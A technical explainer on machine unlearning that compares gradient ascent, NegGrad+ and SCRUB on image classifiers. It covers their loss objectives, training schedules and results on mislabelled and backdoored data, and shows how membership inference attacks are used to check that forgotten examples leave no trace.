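# SCRUB and gradient ascent as methods of machine unlearning

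## The unlearning problem and gradient ascent, the simplest method

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Part of the demand is legal, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for their personal data to be deleted. Deleting a photograph from a company's disks does not change a neural network that has already trained on it. Developers also want to undo the effects of wrong labels, outdated facts or examples planted by an attacker when they discover them in the training data.

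The *forget set* contains the training examples whose influence must be removed, and the *retain set* contains the rest of the training data. The *original model* is the model trained on both sets, before any unlearning.

Discarding the original model and training a new one on the retain set alone is certain to work, because the forget set plays no part in the computation and so cannot affect the weights. This *retrained model* is the usual reference for successful unlearning. The field exists because retraining is expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost more than 100 million dollars, and new deletion requests would require retraining again. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) points out that retraining may also be impossible because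 some of the private data is no longer available. A developer who plans ahead can split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and later retrain only the models that used the forgotten examples. But each model then learns from less data, and the developer has to run all of them to get one prediction.

Gradient ascent and its relatives need less compute but give weaker guarantees. They briefly adjust the original model's weights to bring it close to the retrained model. Hayes and colleagues note that distance between weights is a poor measure of closeness, since two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, and two training runs on the same data end at different weights. So researchers mostly compare the models' outputs.

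A classifier outputs a score, called a *logit*, for each possible label, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If p is the probability on an example's training label, the *cross-entropy loss* on that example is −log p, where log is the natural logarithm. The loss is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training lowers the average of this loss.

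*KL divergence* compares two sets of probabilities across all labels, not just one. The divergence from P to Q is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all labels, and it is zero only when P and Q are equal. Its value depends on the order of the distributions. If P gives two labels probabilities of 90 and 10 percent and Q gives them 50 percent each, the divergence is about 0.37 from P to Q and 0.51 from Q to P.

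In a *membership inference attack*, an attacker uses a model's output on an example to guess whether that example was in the training data. This often works because models tend to have a lower loss on examples they trained on. To test whether a model still leaks information after unlearning, the attacker tries to distinguish forgotten examples from examples that were never in the training data. If the attacker does no better than random guessing, the unlearning has withstood that particular attack.

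### Three purposes

*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) argues that what counts as forgetting depends on the purpose of unlearning. The paper also introduced SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to move away from the original on the forget set and stay close to it on the retain set. Much of the argument relies on the *forget error*, the share of forget-set examples for which the model no longer predicts the training label.

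If the forget set captures unwanted behaviour, such as a bias, the model should never again give those examples their training labels, so the ideal forget error is 100 percent.

Unlearning can also be used when some training labels are wrong. "Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning" tests this by swapping labels between two classes of images and putting all the mislabelled images, and nothing else, into the forget set. Unlearning succeeds if the model stops confusing the two classes, especially on images it wasn't trained on.

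For privacy, the forget error should be only as high as the retrained model's, which depends on what remains in the retain set. Kurmanji and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes. When they removed one whole class, the retrained model got every forgotten image wrong because it had no examples of that class to learn from. When they removed only 100 images of the class, the retrained model's forget error was about 30 percent, because it had learned the class from the remaining images and could recognise most of the missing ones. A forget error of 100 percent on those 100 images would suit someone who wants to suppress a behaviour, but an attacker could then identify the images because the model would do far worse on them than on others of the same class.

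Not everyone would count the bias case as unlearning. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019), the source of much of the field's vocabulary, takes the retrained model as the target throughout and states that 100 percent error is not the aim. *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) calls stopping an unwanted output "behavioural suppression" and warns that the data may still be in the weights. The stricter definition seems right, because if the retain set carries the same bias, the retrained model will carry it too, and perfectly removing the forget set's influence would leave the bias in place. Still, a developer who needs to fix a model's behaviour may care little about the definition.

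### NegGrad: training in reverse

Ordinary training works by gradient descent. At each step the program takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient g of their average loss, which is the direction in which a change of the weights raises the loss fastest. It then moves the weights w a small distance the opposite way:

w ← w − ηg

where η is the step size, or learning rate. NegGrad flips the sign. It starts from the original model, takes its batches from the forget set alone, computes their gradient g_f and moves uphill:

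w ← w + ηg_f

It repeats this for some number of epochs (passes through the forget set) and stops. The method needs no retain data, and with a forget set of 100 images each epoch takes very little compute.

There is a decent argument for the first step of gradient ascent. Golatkar and colleagues observe that at a minimum of the total training loss, the gradients from the forget set and the retain set cancel exactly. A very small step that increases the forget loss therefore also decreases the retain loss, as one would want. But once the weights have moved from that minimum, the two gradients need not cancel.

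The same paper is the usual source for the method, which it calls "Negative Gradient" and uses as one of four baselines. It describes the method in two incompatible ways. According to the caption of the main results table, the method trains on the forget set in the direction of increasing loss. According to the main text and the appendix, it trains on *all* the data, with the gradient multiplied by −1 for the forget examples and the loss capped at chance level so that it cannot diverge. Later papers kept the name and mostly used the caption's version.

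Negative Gradient did badly as a baseline. The authors tried to make a network forget 100 images of a class, once with CIFAR-10 and once with a set of celebrity faces. After Negative Gradient, the forget error was still 0.0 percent in both cases, while the retrained models had forget errors of 19.3 and 15.3 percent. With a whole class as the forget set, the error reached 100 percent, the same as for the retrained model, but the network recovered the class very quickly when trained on the full data again. The authors concluded that the method had removed very little information from the weights.

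### Why ascent starts slowly and then runs away

If p is the probability the model assigns to the training label, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that label's logit is p − 1, which is negative. Gradient ascent adds a positive multiple of this gradient to the logit, which lowers it.

| Probability p on the training label | Loss, −log p | Gradient on its logit, p − 1 |
|---|---|---|
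| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | −0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | −0.9999 |

A well-trained model usually sits in the top row for its training images, so ascent hardly moves at first. By the third row it is taking almost full steps, on an example that the model already gets wrong. Suppose a classifier has two labels and ascent acts directly on the two logits with a step size of 0.1. Going from p = 0.99 to p = 0.5 takes a little over 500 steps, and going from there to p = 0.01 takes about 28. In real networks ascent changes the weights and only indirectly changes the logits, but the asymmetry is the same, so a stopping point chosen slightly too late can be very wrong. The slow start probably also helps to explain the 0.0 percent in the experiment above, if the sign-flipped images were competing with tens of thousands of others on which training continued as normal.

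Ordinary descent slows as p approaches 1, because p − 1 shrinks towards zero. Ascent has no such limit, because the loss −log p has no upper bound. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that the model can always raise the loss further by driving the label's probability closer to zero.

The gradient on the logit vanishes when the model is confident, and it never exceeds 1 in size. Yang (2025) is therefore a little loose in saying, in *CE-U*, that gradients explode when the model is not confident. The derivative with respect to the probability itself, −1/p, does explode, and is already −100 at p = 0.01. This is the quantity that *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (2024) discusses. Softmax cancels this growth when the gradient is passed back to the logit, because a very small probability barely responds to its own logit.

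The problem in the weights has a different cause, which is that the gradient with respect to the logits doesn't fade as ascent continues. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) shows that in standard feedforward networks, the logits become large as ascent drives the loss towards its maximum, and the weights and their gradients can grow without limit. Each weight's gradient depends on the size of the other weights, so larger weights produce larger gradients, which make the weights grow further.

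### Why the retained data suffers

The damage spreads beyond the forget set because the model uses the same weights for every example, and this spread is the main reason the damage matters. The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which scores an input x by the inner product w·x. An ascent step on a forgotten input x_f adds some multiple of x_f to w, so it changes the score of any other input x by that multiple of x_f·x. Suppose both inputs have length 1 and their inner product is 0.8. An update that lowers the forgotten input's score by 1 then lowers the other input's score by 0.8. If the inner product were zero, the other input's score would not change.

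In a deep network, gradients take the place of inputs. A small ascent step changes the retain loss by approximately η times the inner product of g_f with g_r, the gradient of the retain loss. When the two gradients point in similar directions, raising the forget loss also raises the retain loss, which is how Mandal and Gottwald explain why ascent damages retained knowledge. Images of the same class share most of the features a network uses to recognise them, so the overlap should be greatest when the forget set is a handful of images from a class the model must keep.

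The best theoretical case for gradient ascent assumes that training examples overlap very little. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) proves that a single ascent step of the right size succeeds for linear classifiers and two-layer networks when the inputs have nearly equal length and are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is close to zero. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, but photographs of the same face are not. For linear classifiers, the resulting weights closely match the direction of the retrained model's weights. The guarantee for two-layer networks is weaker, because the new weights nearly meet conditions that any fully retrained model must meet but that other solutions can meet too. The theorem also covers only one step, whereas NegGrad takes many, and in some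 settings ascent provably moves away from the retrained model.

### NegGrad+: ascent with a counterweight

The obvious repair is to keep training on the retain set at the same time. Kurmanji and colleagues did this to give SCRUB a stronger competitor than ascent alone. Their version minimises

L(w) = β × (mean loss on the retain set) − (1 − β) × (mean loss on the forget set)

with β between 0 and 1. The minus sign turns descent on the second term into ascent on the forget loss. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that this combination is more stable than pure ascent and performs better. It is still a tug of war, and *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the two gradients as competing and cancelling each other.

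Another option is to finish ascent before training on the retain set. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) runs two epochs of pure ascent, then switches to ordinary training. For the image dataset CIFAR-100, its learning rate is 0.001 during ascent and at most 0.1 afterwards. Tran and Woo also use a smaller step size for the forget set to keep ascent under control.

Papers use these names inconsistently. Kurmanji and colleagues call their combined loss "NegGrad", as does *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*. *AI Engram* (2026) reserves "NegGrad" for ascent on the forget set alone and calls the combined loss "NegGrad+". This report uses the latter convention from here on because it is more useful. Work on language models usually calls NegGrad "gradient ascent" (GA) and the combination of ascent and descent "gradient difference".

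NegGrad+ depends heavily on β, which Kurmanji and colleagues tuned to get a high forget error without badly reducing accuracy on the retain set and on held-out validation images. They chose 0.95 for their small datasets and 0.9999 for the large ones, and report that training soon explodes when β is small. Even a β of 0.9999 leaves forgetting active, because each term is a mean and the two sets differ enormously in size.

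In the experiment with 100 images forgotten out of 40,000, each of the 39,900 retained images has a weight of 0.9999/39,900, or about 0.000025. Each forgotten image has a weight of 0.0001/100, or 0.000001, so a retained image counts about 25 times as much as a forgotten one. If β had stayed at 0.95, each forgotten image would have counted about 21 times as much as a retained one, which makes the explosions less surprising. In the small experiments, with 25 images forgotten out of 500, a β of 0.95 gives every image the same weight.

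A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sizes of the two sets. For sets of fixed size, a β of 0.999 gives forgetting more weight than 0.9999 does. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) applies the same formula to language models with β at 0.999, but its retain set is only as large as its forget set, so each retained example counts 999 times as much as a forgotten one.

Even a weight of 25 to 1 in favor of the retained images protects them less than the ratio suggests. An image that the model classifies with p = 0.99 has a logit gradient of 0.01, which the weight raises to 0.25. A forgotten image that has fallen to p = 0.01 has a gradient of 0.99, about four times as large. The retained images can therefore offset the forgotten ones only by outnumbering them, or by getting worse until their own gradients grow. In the experiment with 100 forgotten CIFAR-10 images, Kurmanji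 and colleagues found that NegGrad+ raised the error on the retain set from zero to 4.1 percent in one of their two networks, a ResNet-18.

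## SCRUB: a student that departs from its teacher on the forget set

Kurmanji and colleagues designed SCRUB to forget without this damage to the retained images. The method starts with two copies of the original model. The *teacher* stays frozen, while the *student* is trained and becomes the unlearned model. In ordinary teacher-student training, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. SCRUB trains the student to do this only on the retain set, and to disagree with the teacher on the forget set.

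For each input, let d be the KL divergence from the teacher's label probabilities to the student's. At the start d is zero everywhere, because the two models are identical. The simplest objective would be to make d as large as possible on the forget set. When the authors tried this, the student got worse on the forget set, as intended, but it also got worse on the retain set. They therefore added a term that penalises distance from the teacher on the retain set:

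minimise (mean d on the retain set) − (mean d on the forget set)

The final version also includes the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

minimise α × (mean d on the retain set) + γ × (mean cross-entropy loss on the retain set) − (mean d on the forget set)

The coefficients α and γ weight the two retain terms. The d term rewards the student for matching all the teacher's probabilities, including the small ones on wrong labels, whereas the cross-entropy depends only on the probability the student gives the training label. The objective resembles that of NegGrad+, which also subtracts a forget term from a retain term.

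### The training schedule

Minimising the whole objective at once made the loss oscillate, which "Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning" attributes to interference between the two aims. SCRUB therefore alternates between them. Each cycle runs a *max-step*, one epoch on the forget set that increases d, and then a *min-step*, one epoch on the retain set that reduces the two retain terms. After the planned number of max-steps, any remaining min-steps repair damage to performance on the retain set.

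To make a ResNet-18 forget a whole class of CIFAR-10, "Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning" uses two max-steps and three min-steps, in the order max, min, max, min, min. Batches contain 512 images in the max-steps and 128 in the min-steps, and the sizes differ to control the number of updates of each kind. With 4,000 forgotten and 36,000 retained images, the student gets 16 updates away from the teacher and about 850 on the retain set. The learning rate starts at 0.0005 and is lowered during training, which the paper describes as crucial for controlling the oscillation.

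They then removed parts of the method to test what each contributes, partly on CIFAR-5, a cut-down dataset with five classes and 100 training images in each. With max-steps alone, the forget error rose, but so did the errors on the retain set and on validation images. With too few max-steps, the forget error fell back again. Without the final run of min-steps, training did not reach a good balance at any epoch. Dropping the cross-entropy term slightly but consistently reduced the model's accuracy, and sometimes increased forgetting. The exact weights mattered less, since the retain error stayed low for every combination of α and γ they tried between 0.1 and 3.

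The final min-steps may be less essential than this suggests. Six of the twelve published settings have equal numbers of max-steps and min-steps, so if the pseudocode is accurate, no min-steps are left for a final run. One of the six is for ResNet on CIFAR-5, the setup used in one of these tests.

### The max-step is almost gradient ascent

Write p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. The KL divergence splits into two sums over the labels:

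KL(p‖q) = Σ p log p − Σ p log q

The teacher is frozen, so the first sum never changes. The rest, −Σ p log q, is the cross-entropy loss with the teacher's probabilities in place of the training label. Maximising the divergence is therefore gradient ascent on the cross-entropy with "soft" labels. The gradient on each of the student's logits is q − p, while NegGrad's gradient on the training label's logit is q − 1. If the teacher gives the training label a probability of 0.99, the two compare as follows:

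| Student's probability on the training label | NegGrad's gradient | Max-step's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 0.98 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.49 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.98 |

Once the student has moved away from the teacher, SCRUB and NegGrad produce gradients of almost the same size on the forget set. The KL divergence, like the loss that NegGrad maximizes, has no upper bound, so max-steps can also make training diverge. Any stability SCRUB has must come mostly from taking few max-steps and many updates on the retain set.

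The top row of the table is hard to explain because SCRUB begins with a max-step, when the student and the teacher are still identical and the gradient is exactly zero. The paper does not explain what first makes the student differ from the teacher. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, would be enough to separate them. Batch normalisation would also be enough if the student rescales its activations with statistics from the current batch and the teacher uses stored averages.

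The direction of the first nudge matters too. If it raised the student's probability to 0.995, the gradient would be positive, and ascent would make the student even more confident in the training label, because that takes it further from the teacher. The forget errors reported below show that the student usually becomes less confident in that label.

Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, prove a related result. If a model fits all its training data perfectly and this minimises the loss on every example, the loss gradients are zero on both the forget set and the retain set, so a single update built from them leaves the model unchanged, apart from any noise the method adds. They count SCRUB among the methods with this problem. The theorem has limited bearing on what happens after many updates, and cross-entropy never quite reaches its minimum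 in practice. But SCRUB's first max-step has a zero gradient no matter how well the original model fits the data.

*f-SCRUB* (Bagheri, Karimian and Aminian, 2025) replaces the KL divergence with other f-divergences. An f-divergence is a sum over labels of Q × f(P/Q), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence. Some f-divergences have an upper limit, which would change how a max-step behaves.

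The Jensen–Shannon divergence, for example, compares each distribution with the average of the two and cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69). In a two-label classifier where the teacher's probability on the training label is 0.99 and the student's is 0.01, the gradient on the logit that separates the labels is about −0.02, compared with −0.98 for the KL divergence. Ascent would therefore slow down by itself once the student got an image wrong. The problem at the start would remain, because any smooth f-divergence has zero gradient when the two distributions are equal, and near that point the Jensen–Shannon gradient is only a quarter as large as the KL gradient.

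### Suppressing unwanted behaviour

Kurmanji and colleagues used ordinary, correctly labelled images in place of biased data to test the suppression of unwanted behaviour, where a higher forget error is better. The experiments therefore measure whether a method can suppress the training labels of chosen images, not whether it removes a real bias from a model's answers to new inputs.

The hardest version was the one with 100 forgotten CIFAR-10 images from a single class. The authors ran each method three times on a ResNet-18 and three times on All-CNN, a simpler convolutional network. The averages, in percent, were:

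| Network | Model | Forget error | Retain error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Retrained | 29.7 | 0.0 | 17.4 |
| ResNet-18 | NegGrad+ | 53.7 | 4.1 | 22.7 |
| ResNet-18 | SCRUB | 70.3 | 0.0 | 18.0 |
| All-CNN | Retrained | 25.7 | 0.0 | 16.5 |
| All-CNN | NegGrad+ | 45.3 | 3.2 | 21.4 |
| All-CNN | SCRUB | 29.3 | 0.0 | 16.6 |

On the ResNet, SCRUB beat NegGrad+ on every measure. On All-CNN it forgot less than NegGrad+ and barely more than the retrained model, a poor result for a method meant to push the forget error towards 100 percent. NegGrad+ also forgot more when 100 photographs of a celebrity were removed from a face dataset. Its forget errors in the two networks were 13.0 and 8.7 percent, against 4.7 and 1.7 percent for SCRUB, but SCRUB did much less damage in these experiments.

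SCRUB's advantage in forgetting was clearest when whole classes were removed. Its forget error was 100 percent, or within rounding of it, for both datasets and both networks. NegGrad+ reached 91.3 and 87.2 percent on CIFAR-10, but only 14.9 and 6.6 percent on the face dataset. The SCRUB paper calls its method by far the most consistent, which is fair across all the experiments, but a developer suppressing a few examples from a class could reasonably prefer NegGrad+ if some loss of accuracy is acceptable.

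SCRUB's published settings also may not transfer to other models. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 unlearning methods using the hyperparameters from each original paper. In one test, a ResNet-18 had to forget 1,000 ordinary images from one CIFAR-10 class. After SCRUB, the model still classified practically all of them correctly, whereas the retrained model got 6.6 percent wrong. When the forget set was the whole class, SCRUB again reached 100 percent forget error. The original model in *MUBox* was considerably more accurate than the one in the SCRUB paper (about 7 percent test error compared with 17 percent), so the published settings may have been too gentle for it.

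### Running time

Kurmanji and colleagues found that SCRUB ran 5.3 to 7.8 times as fast as retraining on CIFAR-10 and about 2 to 2.8 times as fast on faces. NegGrad+ ran 2.3 to 3.4 times as fast as retraining on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 to 2.4 times as fast on faces.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, report an average of 17 minutes for SCRUB and 50 minutes for retraining, or 34 percent of the retraining time. In MUBox, SCRUB took 3 percent. Much of this difference probably comes from the length of the training runs. The MUBox model originally trained for 200 epochs, so a few epochs of unlearning take little time by comparison. Goel and colleagues gave SCRUB 1,000 updates, a quarter of the 4,000 needed to train a CIFAR-10 model from scratch.

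### Correcting wrong labels

SCRUB's best results come from experiments with wrong labels. Kurmanji and colleagues took two of the five classes in CIFAR-5 and swapped the labels of 50 images from each, which was half of the training images in those classes. The 100 mislabelled images formed the forget set. To measure the remaining confusion, they counted how many of the 200 test images from these classes the model assigned to the other class of the pair. They repeated the experiment on the full CIFAR-10 with 4,000 swapped labels and 2,000 test images from the affected classes. The results for ResNet were:

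| Model | Confusions, CIFAR-5 | Confusions, CIFAR-10 | All errors on the two classes, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.0 | 356.0 | 31.2% |
| NegGrad+ | 69.0 | 46.0 | 41.1% |
| SCRUB | 19.7 | 30.3 | 15.1% |
| Retrained | 18.3 | 31.3 | 14.8% |

SCRUB's results are close to those of retraining in every column. On CIFAR-10, NegGrad+ also removed most of the confusion between the two classes, but the overall error on those classes rose because the model now assigned many of their images to the other eight classes.

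The weak result of NegGrad+ on CIFAR-5 may be partly due to tuning. With 100 forgotten and 400 retained images, the paper's β of 0.95 gives each retained image almost five times the weight of a forgotten one. Consistent with this, NegGrad+ left an average of 87 percent of the mislabelled images with their wrong labels, and the result varied greatly between runs.

SCRUB probably forgets wrong labels more easily than ordinary images because, after the swap, the retained images of both classes all have correct labels, so the min-steps teach the student to label the mislabelled images correctly too. If the forgotten images have correct labels, the min-steps on retained images of the same class reinforce those labels and counteract the max-steps.

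Li and colleagues found a similar contrast. In their benchmark, SCRUB failed to forget 1,000 ordinary images, but it was among the most effective methods when they swapped 2,500 labels between pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and it remained effective with 5,000.

### Poisoned data

In a *backdoor attack*, someone adds a small visual pattern to some training images and gives them all the same wrong label. The trained model behaves normally except on images with the pattern, for which it predicts the attacker's label. Li and colleagues put a patch of 4 by 4 pixels on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and later used exactly those images as the forget set. SCRUB and most of the other methods removed the backdoor and kept the model accurate, which suggests that the test was easy.

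*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, a 2025 paper by Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, reaches the much bleaker conclusion stated in its title. Block and colleagues cite it as evidence that methods based on loss gradients struggle in practice. Their explanation is that ascent encourages a model to get the forgotten examples wrong, which is different from forgetting them.

They illustrate this with a small network that learns a sine curve from clean data and some poisoned points, all with the value 1.5. After unlearning, they measured the largest gap between the network's output and the true curve, and took the median of 20 trials. Gradient ascent on the poisoned points gave a gap of 3.6 after 10 epochs, 28 after 100 and 1,700 after 1,000. NegGrad+ gave gaps of 3.7, 1.8 and 2.3, which were far smaller after 100 and 1,000 epochs, but its final gap was still larger than the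 1.6 from ordinary training on the clean points. The methods that used ascent went wrong even in regions far from the poisoned points. SCRUB was not tested because it needs a model that outputs probabilities for labels, but its max-steps also reward a student without limit for being wrong.

In all of these experiments, the developer is assumed to have found every bad example. Goel and colleagues varied the share found from 10 percent to 100 percent. In one experiment, they poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images, or 1 percent of the training data, with a backdoor. Even retraining didn't help until the developer had found at least 80 percent of the poisoned images, because the rest stayed in the retain set and reintroduced the backdoor. SCRUB removed the backdoor only when the developer had found most of the poisoned images and chosen suitable hyperparameters.

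Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (*Potion*, 2024) blame the alternating schedule, since each epoch on the contaminated retain set can restore what the previous epoch removed. They did not test this explanation on SCRUB itself, but it fits the objective well. On a poisoned image still in the retain set, the cross-entropy term rewards the attacker's label, and the d term rewards agreement with a teacher that has the backdoor.

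Selective Synaptic Dampening, which does no training on the retain set, did remove the backdoor when only 10 percent of the poisoned examples were known. It shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set. But it lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on clean images by about nine percentage points, and it failed completely on swapped labels.

Goel and colleagues mislabelled half of the cats in CIFAR-10 as dogs and half of the dogs as cats. SCRUB improved gradually as more of the wrong labels became known, but continuing to train on the retain set alone worked better. This seems to contradict Kurmanji and colleagues, who found that such training still left 79.3 of the 92.0 confusions on CIFAR-5. But Goel and colleagues continued for a quarter as long as the original training, with the original settings, so their version was probably much stronger. They also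 seem to have changed SCRUB slightly. Their main text describes the usual max-step, but their appendix describes gradient ascent on the ordinary loss. This change should make little difference after the first few updates if the teacher is confident.

SCRUB did well with incomplete knowledge of the poisoned data in one case, a model that decides whether scans of lymph nodes contain cancer that has spread. After Goel and colleagues planted a backdoor in the model, SCRUB recovered much of the lost accuracy even when only a small part of the poison had been identified, while retraining still needed most of it to be identified. The researchers had predicted this because the model has only two possible answers, so moving away from the wrong label always means moving towards the right one, which is not true of a model with ten classes.

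## When to stop: rewinding, privacy tests and comparison with retraining

When the aim is privacy, SCRUB can forget too much. In the experiment on forgetting 100 CIFAR-10 images of dogs, the ResNet-18 misclassified about 70 percent of them after SCRUB, more than twice as many as the retrained model. Suppose the unlearned model misclassifies about 30 percent of the dogs it has never seen. Someone who guesses "deleted" for every misclassified dog and "never seen" for every other dog would be right about 70 percent of the time. A forget error of zero also exposes the deleted images, because a model rarely classifies every unfamiliar dog correctly.

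### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

Retraining would reveal the right forget error, but a developer who could afford to retrain would not need SCRUB. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore estimate it, in a variant of the method called SCRUB+R (for "SCRUB and Rewind"):

1. Collect a validation set of held-out images with the same mix of classes as the forget set. If the forget set contains only dogs, so does the validation set.
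2. Run SCRUB as usual and save a checkpoint after every epoch.
3. Measure the final model's error on the validation set. This is the reference error.
4. Go back to the checkpoint whose forget error is closest to the reference error.

The reasoning is that the final model has forgotten about as much as it can, so any remaining ability to classify held-out dogs must come from the retain set. That is plausible, but the final model has also been through every max-step. If these steps damaged its general ability to recognise dogs, the reference error will be too high.

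The authors tested SCRUB+R with a simple membership inference attack. They trained a logistic regression classifier to guess, from the model's loss on an image, whether the image came from the forget set or was a test image of the same class. They then scored it on images it had not trained on, where 50 percent accuracy is ideal for privacy. The attack's accuracy with 100 forgotten images was, in percent:

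| Model | ResNet-18 | All-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.3 | 71.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| SCRUB | 78.0 | 54.3 |
| SCRUB+R | 58.7 | 54.3 |
| Retrained | 54.0 | 48.7 |

On the ResNet, SCRUB made the deleted images easier to identify than they were before unlearning, and rewinding undid most of the harm. The remaining gap between SCRUB+R and retraining may be partly noise, because with about 200 images to classify, chance alone typically shifts the attack's accuracy by three or four points in a single run. On All-CNN, SCRUB's forget error was already close to the retrained model's, and the rewinding procedure kept the final checkpoint.

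The authors ran this attack in four CIFAR-10 experiments, and rewinding changed the result in only one. They expect rewinding to matter most when the forget set is a small part of a class, because the many remaining images of that class keep the reference error low. Tests with 100 to 200 forgotten images fit this.

The SCRUB paper also acknowledges a failure that rewinding cannot fix. SCRUB is tuned to protect accuracy on the retain and validation sets, so training sometimes ends before the forget error has risen far enough. In that case, no saved checkpoint is likely to have forgotten enough. For example, SCRUB failed to forget 1,000 ordinary images in the MUBox benchmark.

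### Attacks tailored to each image

The simple attack applies one rule to every image, so it ignores what is normal for each one. For example, models that never trained on an ordinary photograph of a dog might usually give it a 95 percent probability of "dog", but give an odd photograph of a dog only 10 percent. If the model gives both photographs 60 percent after unlearning, an attacker using one general rule can infer little, because many unseen dogs also get 60 percent. An attacker who knows what is normal for each photograph can see that both values are suspicious.

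The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses this idea. The attacker trains many "shadow models" on different subsets of similar data, so that only some of them are trained on a given image. Kurmanji and colleagues adapted LiRA to unlearning by comparing shadow models that were trained on the image and then put through unlearning with shadow models that were never trained on it.

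For each shadow model, the attacker takes the probability p on the correct label and rescales it to log(p/(1 − p)), which makes the values closer to a bell curve. The attacker then fits one curve to the "forgotten" group and another to the "never seen" group. Perfect unlearning would make these curves identical. To test an image, the attacker compares the heights of the two curves at the target model's rescaled output. If the "forgotten" curve is four times as high, the attacker puts the probability that the image was forgotten at 80 percent.

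In this first test, SCRUB with a filter instead of rewinding resisted the attack best, and NegGrad+ also did well. The filter kept only runs whose forget error was within 0.1 of the validation error.

Two of SCRUB's four authors also worked on the larger study by Hayes and colleagues, who call their version of the attack U-LiRA. They trained 256 ResNet-18 models, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images, and had each one forget 40 sets of 200 dog images, producing 10,240 unlearned models per method before they removed failed runs. Half served as shadow models and half as targets. For each of the 5,000 dog images in the training data, the attacker had 128 shadow models that had forgotten it and 128 that had never been trained on it.

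Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the simple attack were both more than 78 percent accurate. After SCRUB, the simple attack's accuracy fell below 55 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over random guessing was two to three times that of the simple attack. If the simple attack had an advantage of 5 points, for example, U-LiRA would be 60 to 65 percent accurate. SCRUB therefore removed much of the leak but left more than the simple attack could detect. Both attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the simple attack, which takes less compute, may still be good enough for choosing between them.

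The averages also hide harm to individual images. Every method tested made some forgotten images easier to identify as training data than before. Unlearning can also reduce the privacy of people who never requested deletion. NegGrad+ made nearly 70 percent of the retained dog images easier to identify, and SCRUB did the same to more than half, probably because both methods train further on the retain set and overfit it.

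These tests give the attacker a lot of help, including knowledge of the training and unlearning procedures and enough computing power to train hundreds of models. The models were also trained without data augmentation (random changes to the images that reduce memorisation) and reached only 73 percent test accuracy. But U-LiRA can miss leaks when its bell curves fit badly. For one CIFAR-10 image, the attack's accuracy was 50.1 percent with bell curves and 55.6 percent with a more flexible fit.

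### Why one stopping point cannot suit every example

SCRUB+R matches only the average error on the forgotten images, so the unlearned model can differ from a retrained one on individual images. Suppose the retrained model would misclassify the first three of ten forgotten images, but the unlearned model misclassifies the last three. Both have a forget error of 30 percent, so SCRUB+R would not detect the difference. But the unlearned model retains information about the first three images and does suspiciously badly on the last three.

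Such mismatches are hard to avoid because a model forgets some examples faster than others. Stopping early leaves the slow ones exposed, and continuing pushes the fast ones past the point where they look like unseen data. Hayes and colleagues tried stopping separately for each example in a language model, excluding it from further updates once its probability had dropped to the level expected of unseen text. Many of these probabilities kept falling anyway, because updates for the other examples affected them too, and U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75 percent.

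Chance makes the problem worse, because a stopping point that protects an image in one run may fail to protect it in another. The researchers followed one CIFAR-10 image through 100 models that differed only in the order of their training batches. On average, U-LiRA gave a probability above 90 percent that the image had been forgotten, but for ten of the models it wrongly classified the image as never having been in the training data.

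### When ascent moves away from the retrained model

Rewinding also assumes that the model passes close to the retrained model at some point during unlearning. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) argues that with gradient ascent, the model often never gets that close. The paper tests NegGrad and a form of NegGrad+ that alternates between ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set.

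Their measure, KLoM (KL divergence of margins), comes from earlier work by Georgiev and colleagues. A margin is how far the score for the correct label exceeds the scores for the other labels. The researchers produce 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models, collect both sets of margins for each image, and calculate the KL divergence between the two distributions. Zero means a perfect match. They report the 95th percentile across images because the average could look good even if many images matched poorly.

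With a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, most runs either barely changed the original model or broke it. Some NegGrad runs seemed to forget ten random images without much damage, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time. A developer without retrained models for comparison would not know which run to pick. For one forget set of 0.2 percent of the training data, some NegGrad+ runs improved forgetting without breaking the model, using about a quarter of the computation needed for retraining.

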